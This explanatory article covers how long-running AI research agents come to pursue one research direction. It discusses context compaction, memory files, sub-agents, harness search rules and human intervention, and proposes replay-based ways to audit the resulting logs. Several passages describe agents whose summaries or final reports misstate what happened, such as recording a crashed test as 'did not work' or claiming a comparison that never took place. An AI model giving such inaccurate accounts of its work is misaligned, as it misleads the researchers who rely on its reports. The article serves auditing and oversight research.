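# How research agents' choices of direction form over long runs, and how to audit them

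## How a research agent works over many sessions and what records it leaves

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues, sometimes for days, with a person checking in only occasionally. Anthropic recommends this approach for well-scoped scientific computing, such as reimplementing a numerical solver. The company cites an earlier project in which its model Claude worked across roughly 2,000 sessions on a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. Over a long run, an agent may also settle on a research direction, meaning the question, hypothesis or line of work it pursues over the alternatives.

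A researcher asks an agent to find out why a training method fails on small datasets and returns two days later to a finished run. In its final report, the agent attributes the failure to noisy labels and supports this with six experiments. The researcher wants to know why the agent pursued that explanation and not another. Maybe it tested the others and they failed. Maybe it tried noisy labels first, got an encouraging result and never went back to the rest. Or maybe a script crashed on the first evening, so the agent dropped the best alternative. Any of these histories could produce the same report, and the agent may never have compared the options directly. To tell the histories apart, the researcher needs to know what information the model had at each step and which records of the run survive. Both depend heavily on the software around the model.

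### The loop

Engineers call that software the harness. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the term covers the loop itself, the tools, the management of context and the guardrails. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model generates text, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a request to run a script or open a paper.
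3. The harness carries out the call, often in a sandbox (an isolated environment where code can run and files can change).
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the history, and the next turn begins.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a reason-then-act loop. The trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and observations over a run.

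The model retains nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's API is stateless, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions each turn. If the harness leaves something out, the model has to work without it or fetch it again with a tool.

In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) builds a small research agent whose loop is easy to follow. The agent compares the organisms that biologists use to study ageing by how quickly a lifespan experiment gives a result, how easily researchers can manipulate the genes, and how well findings transfer to humans. It has three tools, for searching files, reading files and recording findings. It reads four review documents, records a note on them, reads four more, records a second note and then writes a synthesis. Each document is about 41,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the eight total about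 329,000.

That total is a problem because a model can take in only so much text at once. Everything the harness sends counts against this limit, called the context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, that averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software-engineering tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the figure probably counts the same history again each time the harness resends it. Even so, the history of a multi-day run will not fit in one window.

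Long contexts also reduce a model's accuracy before they reach the limit. Chen and colleagues cite accuracy losses of roughly 14% to 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still present. Researchers call this effect context rot. Anthropic describes the model's attention as a finite budget and advises developers to supply the smallest set of useful tokens they can. Harnesses therefore cut the history often, and well before it reaches the limit.

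### Compaction

The most common way to cut context is compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a shorter version, usually a written summary, from which the agent continues. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, as of November 2026, describes three options. The application can request a summary at any time, the option Anthropic recommends. The API can also produce one automatically once the input passes a set number of tokens, or the developer can write a separate summarizer. In the first two cases, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers. An application that requests its own summaries can keep the last few turns word for word and let the agent keep working while Claude writes the summary.

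The default settings matter because many developers will leave them alone. As of May 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for automatic compaction and a minimum of 50,000. The default prompt includes an instruction to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not specifically mention the options that the agent turned down, or its reasons. A developer who wants those in the summary has to supply a prompt, which replaces the default entirely.

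OpenAI also lets developers set a threshold or request compaction, but it returns an encrypted item that people cannot read. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts by default when the context reaches 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save what it needs to memory. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic recommends much lower thresholds, 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. With a threshold of 100,000 tokens, a run that takes in 2 million tokens of new material compacts about twenty times.

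A fixed threshold triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing, whether it has just closed a question or is halfway through comparing two hypotheses. Li and colleagues built a harness that prompts the model at intervals to say whether a sub-task has ended, and compacts only if the answer is yes. Fixed thresholds are still the usual arrangement, so some of the cuts an investigator finds in the history will fall at arbitrary points in the reasoning.

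Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the whole procedure as a recursion. Let $z_t$ be the context that the model receives at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes, $o_t$ the observation that comes back, $B$ the budget in tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ the compressor. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the harness adds one text to the end of another. Then

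$$
z_{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t) & \text{if this fits within } B,\\
\mathcal{C}\big(z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t);\, B\big) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In words, the new context is the old one plus the latest action and observation for as long as that fits, and otherwise a compressed version of the same thing. The compressor works on $z_t$, the context as it stands, and not on the original history. After the first compaction $z_t$ already begins with a summary. If $S_n$ is the $n$-th summary and $\Delta_n$ the stretch of raw history since the one before, then $S_n = \mathcal{C}(S_{n-1}, \Delta_n)$, and three rounds give

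$$
S_3 = \mathcal{C}\big(\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{C}(\Delta_1), \Delta_2), \Delta_3\big).
$$

A detail from the first stretch reaches the third summary only if the agent keeps it through three rewritings or looks it up again after dropping it.

In He's ageing example, the first four reviews come to about 165,000 tokens, so at the default threshold the agent compacts once before it has finished with them. The next four come to about 164,000 and force a second compaction, which summarizes the first summary along with everything else. If the task had been to recommend a single organism, then unless the agent reopened the files, it would have compared a twice-summarized account of the nematode from the first batch with a once-summarized account of the rhesus monkey from the second.

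### Clearing, resets, files and sub-agents

One method less drastic than compaction is to clear old tool results. The harness or the provider replaces the text of a long paper, for example, with a short placeholder but keeps the record that the agent opened it. The agent can reopen the paper if it needs to. In the version that He describes, clearing starts by default at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses.

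A more drastic option is a context reset. Anthropic used resets in a harness for building applications, where each new agent started with an empty context window and a structured handoff document from the previous agent. Resets were needed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. The problem largely went away with Claude Opus 4.5, so the developers dropped the resets and relied on automatic compaction. The records left by the same task can therefore be handoff documents or summaries, depending on the harness.

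In either case the work falls into sessions. A session here is a stretch of work within one context window, after which the agent continues from a summary, from files or from both. (Usage varies. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, "session" means the log of the entire run.)

Agents rely heavily on files to carry information between sessions. AI Engineer describes a pattern, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an initializer first turns a vague request into a feature list, a progress file, a setup script, flags showing which features pass their tests, and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. For scientific computing, Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* reports a simpler recommendation to keep the project's instructions in one file, CLAUDE.md, and use another, CHANGELOG.md, as long-term memory that moves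 with the project.

Memory here means information stored outside the context window and loaded back into it later. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model commands to view, create, edit, delete and rename files, while the developer provides the storage. A note the agent wrote on Monday can enter the context on Wednesday as a tool result, next to whatever else the agent has just read. The contents of these notes vary a lot between models. *Agent Harness Design* compares models playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files, many of them with things that characters had said, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 files, including one of lessons from its own failures.

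The last device is delegation, in which the main agent starts a sub-agent with a fresh context window, gives it a piece of the work and receives a short result. If a sub-agent surveys five possible methods and reports only the two it favored, the main agent chooses between those two. The other three are recorded only in the sub-agent's trajectory, if the harness saved it. Agents that write code to process their tool results create a similar gap, because only the code's output reaches the model. Developers accept this because it improves performance. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% once it could filter its results this way.

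### What a run leaves behind

A finished run can leave all of the following, though few runs leave every item complete.

| Record | Who or what writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or event log | The harness | After each model output and each tool result |
| Visible reasoning | The model | Within a turn, before or between tool calls |
| Compaction summaries and handoffs | Usually the same model, on the provider's servers or through the harness | At a token threshold, on request or at a reset |
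| Progress and memory files | The model, through tool calls; sometimes a person | Whenever the instructions or the model's own judgement prompt an entry |
| Code history | The model, through commits to a repository | At each commit |
| Experiment outputs | The programs that the agent runs | During and after each experiment |
| Sub-agent reports | Each sub-agent | When it finishes its piece of work |
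| Final report | The model | At the end, from the context it has left |

Software records the transcript and the experiment outputs automatically, while the model writes all the other records and so chooses what they include. The agent also has some influence over the outputs, because it decides what its scripts save.

These records can also be lost in different ways. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that developers can use to clear the model's thinking from earlier turns. Memory files are edited in place, so an edit can erase earlier notes unless the storage keeps old versions. If the agent abandons a line of work before committing any of it, the code history won't show it. The transcript is the most complete record, but its survival depends on where it is stored. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agents, the log shared a container with the harness and the sandbox,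 so it was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log to separate, durable storage, where the harness only adds events to the end.

Vendors have begun to advertise records as a feature. In June, Anthropic (2026) launched a workbench for scientists and promised "auditable artifacts". These should help someone check a result, but they might not show why the agent worked on that result instead of another, even if every number in them is right.

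### What the model saw and what the log holds

Min and colleagues distinguish the complete history $h_t$ from the agent-visible context $z_t$. The history contains the task and every action and observation before step $t$, while the context is what the model could see at that step. The two are the same until the context is first compacted or cleared. After that they differ, and the model acts on $z_t$ alone.

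Most of the difference between the log and the model's context is material that the log holds and the model no longer has: compacted messages, cleared tool results, and the inner workings of sub-agents. But the context can also contain text that a bare list of actions and results would omit, such as compaction summaries or a warning from the harness that compaction is near. Removed material can also return. Anthropic's hosted agents can query their own event log and retrieve part of it, so a result missing from the context at step 300 may be back at step 301. The harness may rearrange or trim the retrieved part before the model receives it.

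This makes a log easy to misread. Anthropic's servers clear old tool results after the application has sent its request, so the application's own copy of the conversation keeps the full text. An investigator who sees a rival paper in that copy at step 300 may conclude that the agent weighed it before choosing, even though the model may have received only a placeholder. The server's response shows when clearing took place, and He's example code saves the turn, the number of results cleared and the tokens freed, but a harness must be written to save this information.

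A log can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping only what is still in the context. OpenAI advises developers that they can drop the items before the latest compaction to keep requests small. This is sensible for speed, but an investigator loses the earlier history unless someone has kept a copy. Under its zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic stores none of the data that passes through compaction once it has returned the response. Anthropic says compacted messages are "recoverable only if they are stored", and in these cases whoever runs the agent has to store them. The researcher with the report on noisy labels should therefore first find out whether the harness saved each prompt as the model received it, or only the events needed to rebuild it.

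## Where a choice of research direction is made

Once the researcher with the report on noisy labels has established which records of the run survive, she needs to know how the direction came about to decide what to look for in them. In some systems, a single model call picks the direction and gives a reason. In others, a search rule in the harness picks it from scores, or a person picks it at the boundary between two branches of work. Sometimes no step picks it, and the agent takes many small steps, each for its own local reason, until only one line of work is still going. Many runs mix these, and an investigator who assumes the wrong one may search for a reason that never existed.

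### A single model call

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built a system around such a call. Their system, BRED, works in rounds of experiments. It keeps the best verified solution so far, which they call the Champion, and a log of past rounds. Before each round, a model call named DECIDE receives both, along with the remaining budget and a survey of published approaches to the task. The model writes an assessment of the situation and then chooses one of four actions:

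- start a new line of work from the original baseline code;
- extend the Champion with a new mechanism from the literature;
- refine the Champion without adding a mechanism;
- stop and deliver the Champion.

The model also writes a goal of at most 40 words, up to three hard constraints if needed, and a rationale that cites evidence from the log. Other components then find papers, draft ideas, and write and run the code. The best result of the round replaces the Champion only if it is strictly better.

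One run used ETTh1, a time-series forecasting dataset, where the baseline had a mean absolute error of 0.4382. In the first three rounds, DECIDE tried strong designs from the survey, and none beat the baseline. In round 4, DECIDE reviewed those failures in its rationale and set a new goal of modeling how the variables in the series depend on each other. That round produced the first Champion, with an error of 0.4226. Three rounds of extensions reduced the error to 0.4172, and DECIDE stopped in round 9 with budget left.

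The recorded rationale for this choice may leave out something that mattered. DECIDE's standing instructions include a sample of a well-written goal for ETTh1. The sample names dependencies between variables as the bottleneck and suggests aiming for an error of about 0.42. In round 4, the model set roughly that goal. The sample did not dictate the choice, since it was also in the prompt during the first three rounds, when the model followed the survey instead. But it may still have influenced the choice, and the rationale Wang and colleagues describe rests on the three failures alone. Separating the two influences would require rerunning round 4 with a different sample.

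Code can also override the model. Until there is a Champion, each round must start from the baseline. In the final 30% of rounds, the model may only refine the Champion or stop. Earlier in the run, if three extensions in a row make no progress, the code changes the next extension into a new line, and it blocks a stop if the Champion improved in either of the last two rounds. When the code overrides an action, it also substitutes a fixed instruction and drops the model's constraints.

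An investigator therefore has to check whether the model or the code determined each move. In a run on CIFAR-100, an image-classification dataset, DECIDE left the Champion's line after one failed extension. The guardrail forces a switch only after three, so the model made that choice itself. In rounds 8 to 10 of the same run, the model refined the Champion, but by then the code allowed it only to refine or stop.

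The goals DECIDE sets are also deliberately broad. After it sets one for a new line or an extension, a planner writes six search plans. Another component drafts an idea for each plan from the papers it finds, and a reviewer scores the ideas for feasibility and grounding in those papers. The reviewer is instructed not to predict which idea will improve the result most. BRED then runs the most feasible ideas (three per round on ETTh1). DECIDE's rationale can therefore explain why the project turned to dependencies between variables, but not why it ended up with one particular mechanism for modeling them, because that depended on feasibility scores and then on measured results.

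Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the history DECIDE could read.

| What DECIDE reads | ETTh1 error (lower is better) | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The Champion and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

They conclude that the decision improves as the model reads more evidence. The three settings rank in the same order on both tasks, which supports this conclusion, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. Without history, every round restarts from the baseline, so that setting also prevents building on the best code. The components that generate ideas read the full log in all three settings, so no setting removed history from the whole loop.

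Chance may matter too, since the paper gives one result per setting on each task. In round 1 there is no history to read, so the three settings should behave alike. But in that round, the run that would later see only the last round beat the 0.4382 baseline, while the full-history run got no better than 0.4608. They differed by more than 0.02, while the best and worst settings in the table differ by only 0.0127. The best of ten rounds varies less than a single round, so the ranking may well hold up, but confirming it would take repeated runs. The ablation also measures how good the results were and gives little evidence about which directions the model chose, except that the no-history run on ETTh1 repeated some.

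HypoSearch, the search agent in *Explore Before Committing* (2026), uses a model call to judge whether there is a choice of direction to make. This detector labels the current state "direct" if the next search step is clear, and "divergent" if several different directions are plausible and there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between them. It doesn't propose hypotheses itself. If the label is "direct", the agent continues along a single path without comparing alternatives, so the label may be the only record of the choice.

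### Search rules in the harness

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, give the model no say in which line of work to continue. Their agent writes machine-learning programs and stores each one in a tree with its score. Let $T_{n-1}$ be the tree after $n-1$ programs, $s$ the program that the agent is building on, $\Sigma$ a summary of the tree, $f$ the model call that writes code, $h$ the scoring function and $\pi$ the search rule. One step is then

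$$
s_n = f\big(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})\big), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n).
$$

The model writes a new program, the harness scores it and adds it to the tree, and the rule selects the program to build on next. If there are still too few initial solutions, the rule calls for a new draft instead. Otherwise it selects a broken program to debug, as long as one remains within a set depth of the tree. It picks at random among the broken programs at the ends of branches, according to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025). If there is nothing to debug, it selects a working program to improve, usually the one with the best score. The model proposes one change at a time to the selected program.

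If three first drafts take different approaches and score 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78, the rule sends the next improvement to the draft that scored 0.81, and the one after that to whichever program is now best, which is either that draft or its descendant. The other two approaches receive no more work and can't catch up, so a lead of 0.01 on a validation set decides the direction. If someone later asks the model why it preferred that approach, any reason it gives is a guess, since the model never made the comparison. The tree and its scores show why the rule selected that approach, but not why the model wrote those three drafts and no others, so part of the choice is still the model's.

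*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) adopts the tree search but has a language model help choose which programs to build on. It works through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research agenda, and ablations, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. At each iteration, there is a preset probability that the system picks a broken program to debug. Otherwise a language model ranks the working programs by their metrics, the course of their training and the quality of their plots. At the end of each stage, a language model also chooses the program that seeds the next one. The stage's other branches go no further, so the handoffs between stages are a sensible place to look for the choice of direction.

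In AI Scientist-v2, a second model, which can read images, also inspects the plots. If it finds unclear labels or a missing legend, the system marks the program as broken and can't choose it for improvement until the system repairs it. In AIDE, an investigator can usually work out from the scores why the rule picked a particular working program to improve, but the choice between broken programs is random. In AI Scientist-v2, the investigator needs the text of the evaluations written by the model that ranks the programs, and that model might still have ranked them differently on another try.

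A harness can also control how long an agent keeps its direction. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) studies Station, a multi-agent system whose supervisor model has instructions to hold agents to their approved direction for at least 60 ticks, the system's unit of time. The supervisor must not propose questions or steer an agent towards another topic. An agent that stays with one idea for 50 ticks in Station is therefore not giving evidence of how promising it finds the idea.

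### People and the instructions they write

Some systems leave the choice to a person. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) lets a scientist select, edit or replace the next hypothesis between branches. People also make choices in systems that are considered autonomous. For the workshop paper that made AI Scientist-v2 known, the system proposed about twenty ideas. Yamada and colleagues then changed its prompt to favor applied topics and got about twenty more. They picked three of the forty or so, ran each several times with different random seeds, and chose the best manuscript for each idea. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The log of the winning run does not record the other ideas or seeds, and a reader could not learn from it why the paper was about compositional regularization (a way of training networks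 to recombine what they know).

A person can also influence the direction without choosing it, by rewording the instructions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes 13 development runs in which only the instructions changed. When the instructions named future research agents as the intended readers, the model proposed mostly questions about language models and research practice (16 of 19 candidates in one run and 15 of 18 in the next) and chose one of them each time. In a later pair of runs with almost the same instructions about the research area, seven of the candidates matched, although neither run had access to the other. The model chose its own question, but from a list that the instructions had largely shaped.

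*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The agent chose each experiment itself, but before the last phase the researchers added five example directions to its instructions, and it went on to try adaptations of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention, which is unusual, and they count adding the examples as one that shaped the direction. Without a record of interventions, an investigator would have to compare successive versions of the instructions to notice such a change.

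### Small steps that add up

The same study shows how a direction can persist without anyone choosing it again. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if the result beat its best design so far and reverted it otherwise. In the second and third phases, every new hypothesis extended the current best design. The agent never went back to a branch it had discarded, even during long stretches without progress. Late in the run, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation on its existing design.

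Safdar and Saadeldin blame the keep-or-revert rule for most of this, since an agent that follows it can only progress by improving on its current version. They attribute the rest to caution after bold attempts failed and a preference for familiar literature. They had one run and no comparison under a different rule, so they can't measure how much each cause contributed. Their explanation also blurs the line between a direction set by a rule and one that accumulates over many steps, because a person wrote the rule but the direction came from applying it a hundred times.

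An early step can affect everything after it. *DeepRewind* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by starting them from either the most or the least plausible of five competing beliefs. When a standard research agent started from the least plausible one, later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions it had committed to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach for the rest of the six days. When automated reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

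Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions. In 626 of the traces, they labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked it to the steps it drew on. The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of these traces and never updated its beliefs in 71%. It revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

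Of the codes, commitment bears most directly on where a choice happens, and it is the hardest to apply. The instructions limited it to commitments that the evidence did not fully support and that the agent refused to revise, so well-supported choices did not count. The annotator could infer a commitment from the agent's actions even when no text stated one, but still found that agents committed to a hypothesis before testing it in only 5% to 11% of traces, depending on the model.

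The headline percentages need some care. They come from GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, all of which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never updated its beliefs in 57% of its traces, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 82% for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent also had nothing to update if its first hypothesis was correct, and many of the tasks were routine procedures that hardly call for a hypothesis.

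Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, also annotated the traces. Three experts checked its work on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels. They seem to have reviewed existing labels, which would reveal wrong labels more readily than missing links. Missing links matter more because the study counted a result as ignored when no later step linked to it. The annotator was told to leave out a link when unsure, and it read the traces in short overlapping windows, so it could have missed an agent using an early result much later. The study also counted every tool output as evidence, so agents that called more tools had more chances to leave something unused. That may be why the rate of ignored evidence was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

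The true rate of ignored evidence could thus be well below 68%. A weaker finding seems safer: most traces contain no visible revision, and few contain an early commitment that an investigator could point to. These were short tasks with known answers, so a multi-day run may look different. (Ríos-García and colleagues also fed agents parts of earlier runs, to test what causes the patterns.)

### When the direction was settled

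If the agent never states its choice, an investigator can still try to find when it happened, starting from the fact that repeated runs of the same agent can end differently. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran an agent eight times on one optimization problem from the same initial state. The best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. When they mapped the submitted programs by similarity of approach, the runs fell into five clusters and mostly stayed there, even though compaction repeatedly shortened the conversation. A language model judged the similarities, but the maps correctly predicted about 85% of the comparisons not used to build them, where chance would give 50%. Several endings were possible at the start of each run, so the investigator looks for the steps that ruled out all but one.

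Take a finished run of $N$ steps that ended in direction $D$. Let $x_t$ be its complete state after step $t$, including the context, the files and the environment. A replay restarts the agent from that state and lets it continue to the end. Define

$$
P(t) = \Pr(\text{a replay from } x_t \text{ ends in } D), \qquad \Delta_t = P(t) - P(t-1).
$$

$P(t)$ describes how the agent, its harness and the task behave together. It is not the agent's confidence in $D$, and the agent could be wrong about $P(t)$. An investigator can only estimate it, by running many replays from saved states.

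A decision is concentrated if one step makes more than half of the rise from $P(0)$ to $P(N)$, meaning the largest $\Delta_t$ exceeds $(1 - P(0))/2$. Otherwise, it is spread.

In every finished run, $P(N) = 1$, because $D$ is defined as the direction in which the run ended and a replay from the final state has nothing left to do. The curve therefore rises to 1 whether the agent weighed its options carefully or picked one at random, so the rise alone is not evidence of deliberation. Runs differ in where the rise happens. If $P(0)$ is already close to 1, little is left to explain within the run, and the cause lies in the instructions, the model's training or a choice that a person made beforehand.

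In a hypothetical example, an agent has to find out why a small language model fails on long inputs. It could study the position encoding (how the model represents word order), the length of the training texts, or attention (how the model relates one part of the input to another). Its final report is on the position encoding.

| Step | What happens | $P(t)$ for A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | 0.40 | |
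| 1 | The agent tests A first, because code for it exists | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2 | The test of A gives a weak result | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| 3 | B's run crashes for lack of memory | 0.52 | +0.10 |
| 4 | A summary says "B did not work" | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| 5 | The agent builds tools for A | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| 6 | The agent defers C | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| 7 | The agent plans its report on A | 1.00 | +0.08 |

The largest step accounts for 0.16 of the net rise of 0.60, or about 27%, so the decision is spread over several steps. A's chance was already 0.92 by the last step, where the agent plans a report on A, though that step looks most like a choice. The only experiment that produced evidence about A came at step 2 and lowered its chance. The rises came from existing code, a crash, a summary, new tools, a postponement and the plan for the report.

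It is tempting to read such a curve as growing conviction. But at any point in a run, the expected next value of $P$ equals its present value. $P(t)$ is an average over everything the agent might do next, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

$$
P(t) = \sum_{x} \Pr(x_{t+1} = x \mid x_t)\, P(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(t+1) \mid x_t\big],
$$

where $P(x)$ is the chance of ending in $D$ from state $x$. Say that at step 1 the agent had a 60% chance of testing A first, which takes $P$ to 0.50. The other 40% of the time it starts elsewhere, and $P$ must then average 0.25, since 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. If the next step were certain to raise A's chance, replays from the present state would already pass through it, and the present value would already be higher.

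The climb in the table comes from looking back at a run that ended in A. Among replays that end in $D$, steps that favor $D$ turn up more often than they do overall. By Bayes' rule, the average next value among those replays is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[P(t+1) \mid x_t, D\big] = P(t) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[P(t+1) \mid x_t\big]}{P(t)}.
$$

For step 1, the variance is 0.015, and the average next value among replays that end in A is 0.4375 instead of 0.40. An upward drift is therefore normal in any finished run, even one that reached its direction by luck.

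The label also depends on what counts as a step. If an investigator treats the crash, the summary and the building of tools as one episode, that episode raises $P$ from 0.42 to 0.80. This is 0.38 of the 0.60, or 63%, so the same decision is now labelled concentrated. An investigator should choose the unit before looking at the numbers. The natural choice is one turn of the loop, with each compaction counted as a separate step.

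An explicit call does not guarantee a concentrated decision, either. If the sample goal in BRED's prompt would eventually have led nearly every run to study the dependencies between variables, then $P$ was already high before round 4, and the DECIDE call there changed it little. In AIDE, the biggest jump in $P$ may come when the harness scores a draft, and no model makes a choice at that step. The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues kept their approach after the first ten hours. This could mean that $P$ was close to 1 from then on, or that it was lower and the agents stayed with their approach partly by luck. One run of each agent is not enough to distinguish the two.

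### Whether a spread decision is a decision

Someone could reasonably object that nobody decided anything in the example. Deciding means considering some options and settling on one, and the agent never compared A, B and C. The rise of $P(t)$ to 1 does not show that a decision was made, because the same would happen with things that plainly make no decisions. If a raindrop lands near the top of a ridge and ends in the eastern valley, its chance of ending there also moves up and down until it reaches 1. On this view, there is no answer to why the agent chose A, and an investigator who looks for one will invent it.

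The objection is right about the word "chose", which suggests a comparison and an overall reason, when the example had neither. But the researcher's practical question doesn't depend on that word. At the start, the run had a 60% chance of ending in B or C, so there were real alternatives. The steps that closed them off had causes, and someone could change those causes and see what happens, for instance by giving B's run more memory or correcting the summary. And unlike the raindrop, the agent responds to what it reads. If it had read in the summary that B's run ran out of memory, it might have tried again with a smaller batch. It had local reasons at several steps, even though no single reason covered the whole run.

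Calling the result a decision is then partly a matter of vocabulary, but the objection limits what an honest account can claim. It would be false to write, "The agent compared three explanations and chose A." An accurate account would be, "The agent tested A first because the code existed, lost B to a crash and never returned to C," from which the researcher can see that B and C are still untested.

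## What summaries and memory change about earlier choices

In the example, the agent took its largest single step towards A when a summary recorded B's crash as "B did not work", although the agent had learned nothing new about B. An investigator who finds such a line needs to know what else summaries tend to leave out about a choice, how often this happens, and whether any proposed remedy would have prevented it.

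### One line through two summaries

When a choice between lines of work is compressed, the summary can drop any one of its parts while keeping the others. These parts are the alternatives, the reason for preferring one, how sure the agent was, where its information came from, and the status of each alternative. Status is easy to blur because an agent that isn't pursuing B may have got a negative result, tried a test that itself failed, put B off, or never looked at it.

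In the example, B was the idea that the model fails on long inputs because its training texts were too short. Suppose the agent noted "B crashed, untested" before the first compaction. Suppose also that the harness compacts again after the agent has planned its report on A, and that the second summary mentions only A and the deferred C.

| | Before compaction | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
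| Text about B | "B crashed, untested" | "B did not work" | None |
| Apparent status of B | Never tested | Tested and failed | Not an option |
| Reason for leaving B | Not enough memory | Missing | Missing |
| Source | One crashed run | Missing | Missing |
| Certainty | Open question | Settled | No question left |

"Did not work" accurately describes the script but not the hypothesis, and a reader of the summary can't tell which one it refers to. The new wording also makes B look like a closed question, so a model that has to save space is more likely to cut it later.

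The first loss changed the direction of the run, and an investigator could replay the run with a corrected summary to check by how much. The second loss could change only the report's account of the run, because the chance of ending in A was already 1.00 by then. The agent writes its report from a context that no longer includes B, so it can't list B as an untested explanation.

Chen and colleagues found a similar case in a real trace. A web-browsing agent had to find a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly verified one candidate, Tom, but had not verified two others, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The correct answer was Tom, but the agent moved on to Declan, never went back to Tom, and answered incorrectly. Omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced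 to compaction across their browsing and coding tasks. Omissions are also harder to notice, because nothing in the summary contradicts the history.

### Why the agent can't tell the histories apart

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent of this kind formally. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the task, including whether B really explains the failure. Let $h_t$ be the complete history and $m_t$ the summary, which the agent keeps rewriting from its previous version. The agent draws its next action $a_t$ from the summary alone:

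$$
s_t \to h_t \to m_t, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t).
$$

The arrows mean that the true state affects the summary only through the history, so the summary can't contain more information about the state than the history does, and it will usually contain less.

Now take two histories. In $h$, B's run crashed. In $h'$, B ran properly and gave a negative result. If both end in the same summary $m$, then for every action $a$

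$$
\Pr(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid m) = \Pr(a \mid h').
$$

The agent is equally likely to take any given action in the two cases. If its files are also the same, the two runs can diverge only after a new observation relevant to B. The agent would most likely have to run B again to get one, and the summary gives it little reason to do so.

A more capable model would not solve this. What a summary supports is an average over the histories that could have produced it:

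$$
P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(s \mid h)\, P(h \mid m).
$$

Suppose B has a 30% chance of being the explanation if its test crashed and a 5% chance if a proper test came back negative. Suppose also that when a summary contains "B did not work", there was a proper test 80% of the time and a crash 20% of the time. A rational reader of the summary then gives B a chance of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. That estimate is correct given only the summary, but if the test actually crashed, it is a third of the 30% that the full history supports.

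A mistaken conclusion stored in memory can sustain itself. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a web service time out several times and stores "API X failed". It avoids the service from then on, so it never finds out that the cause was a temporary limit on requests. Once memory holds only the conclusion, the agent has to gather new evidence to make the case for any alternative.

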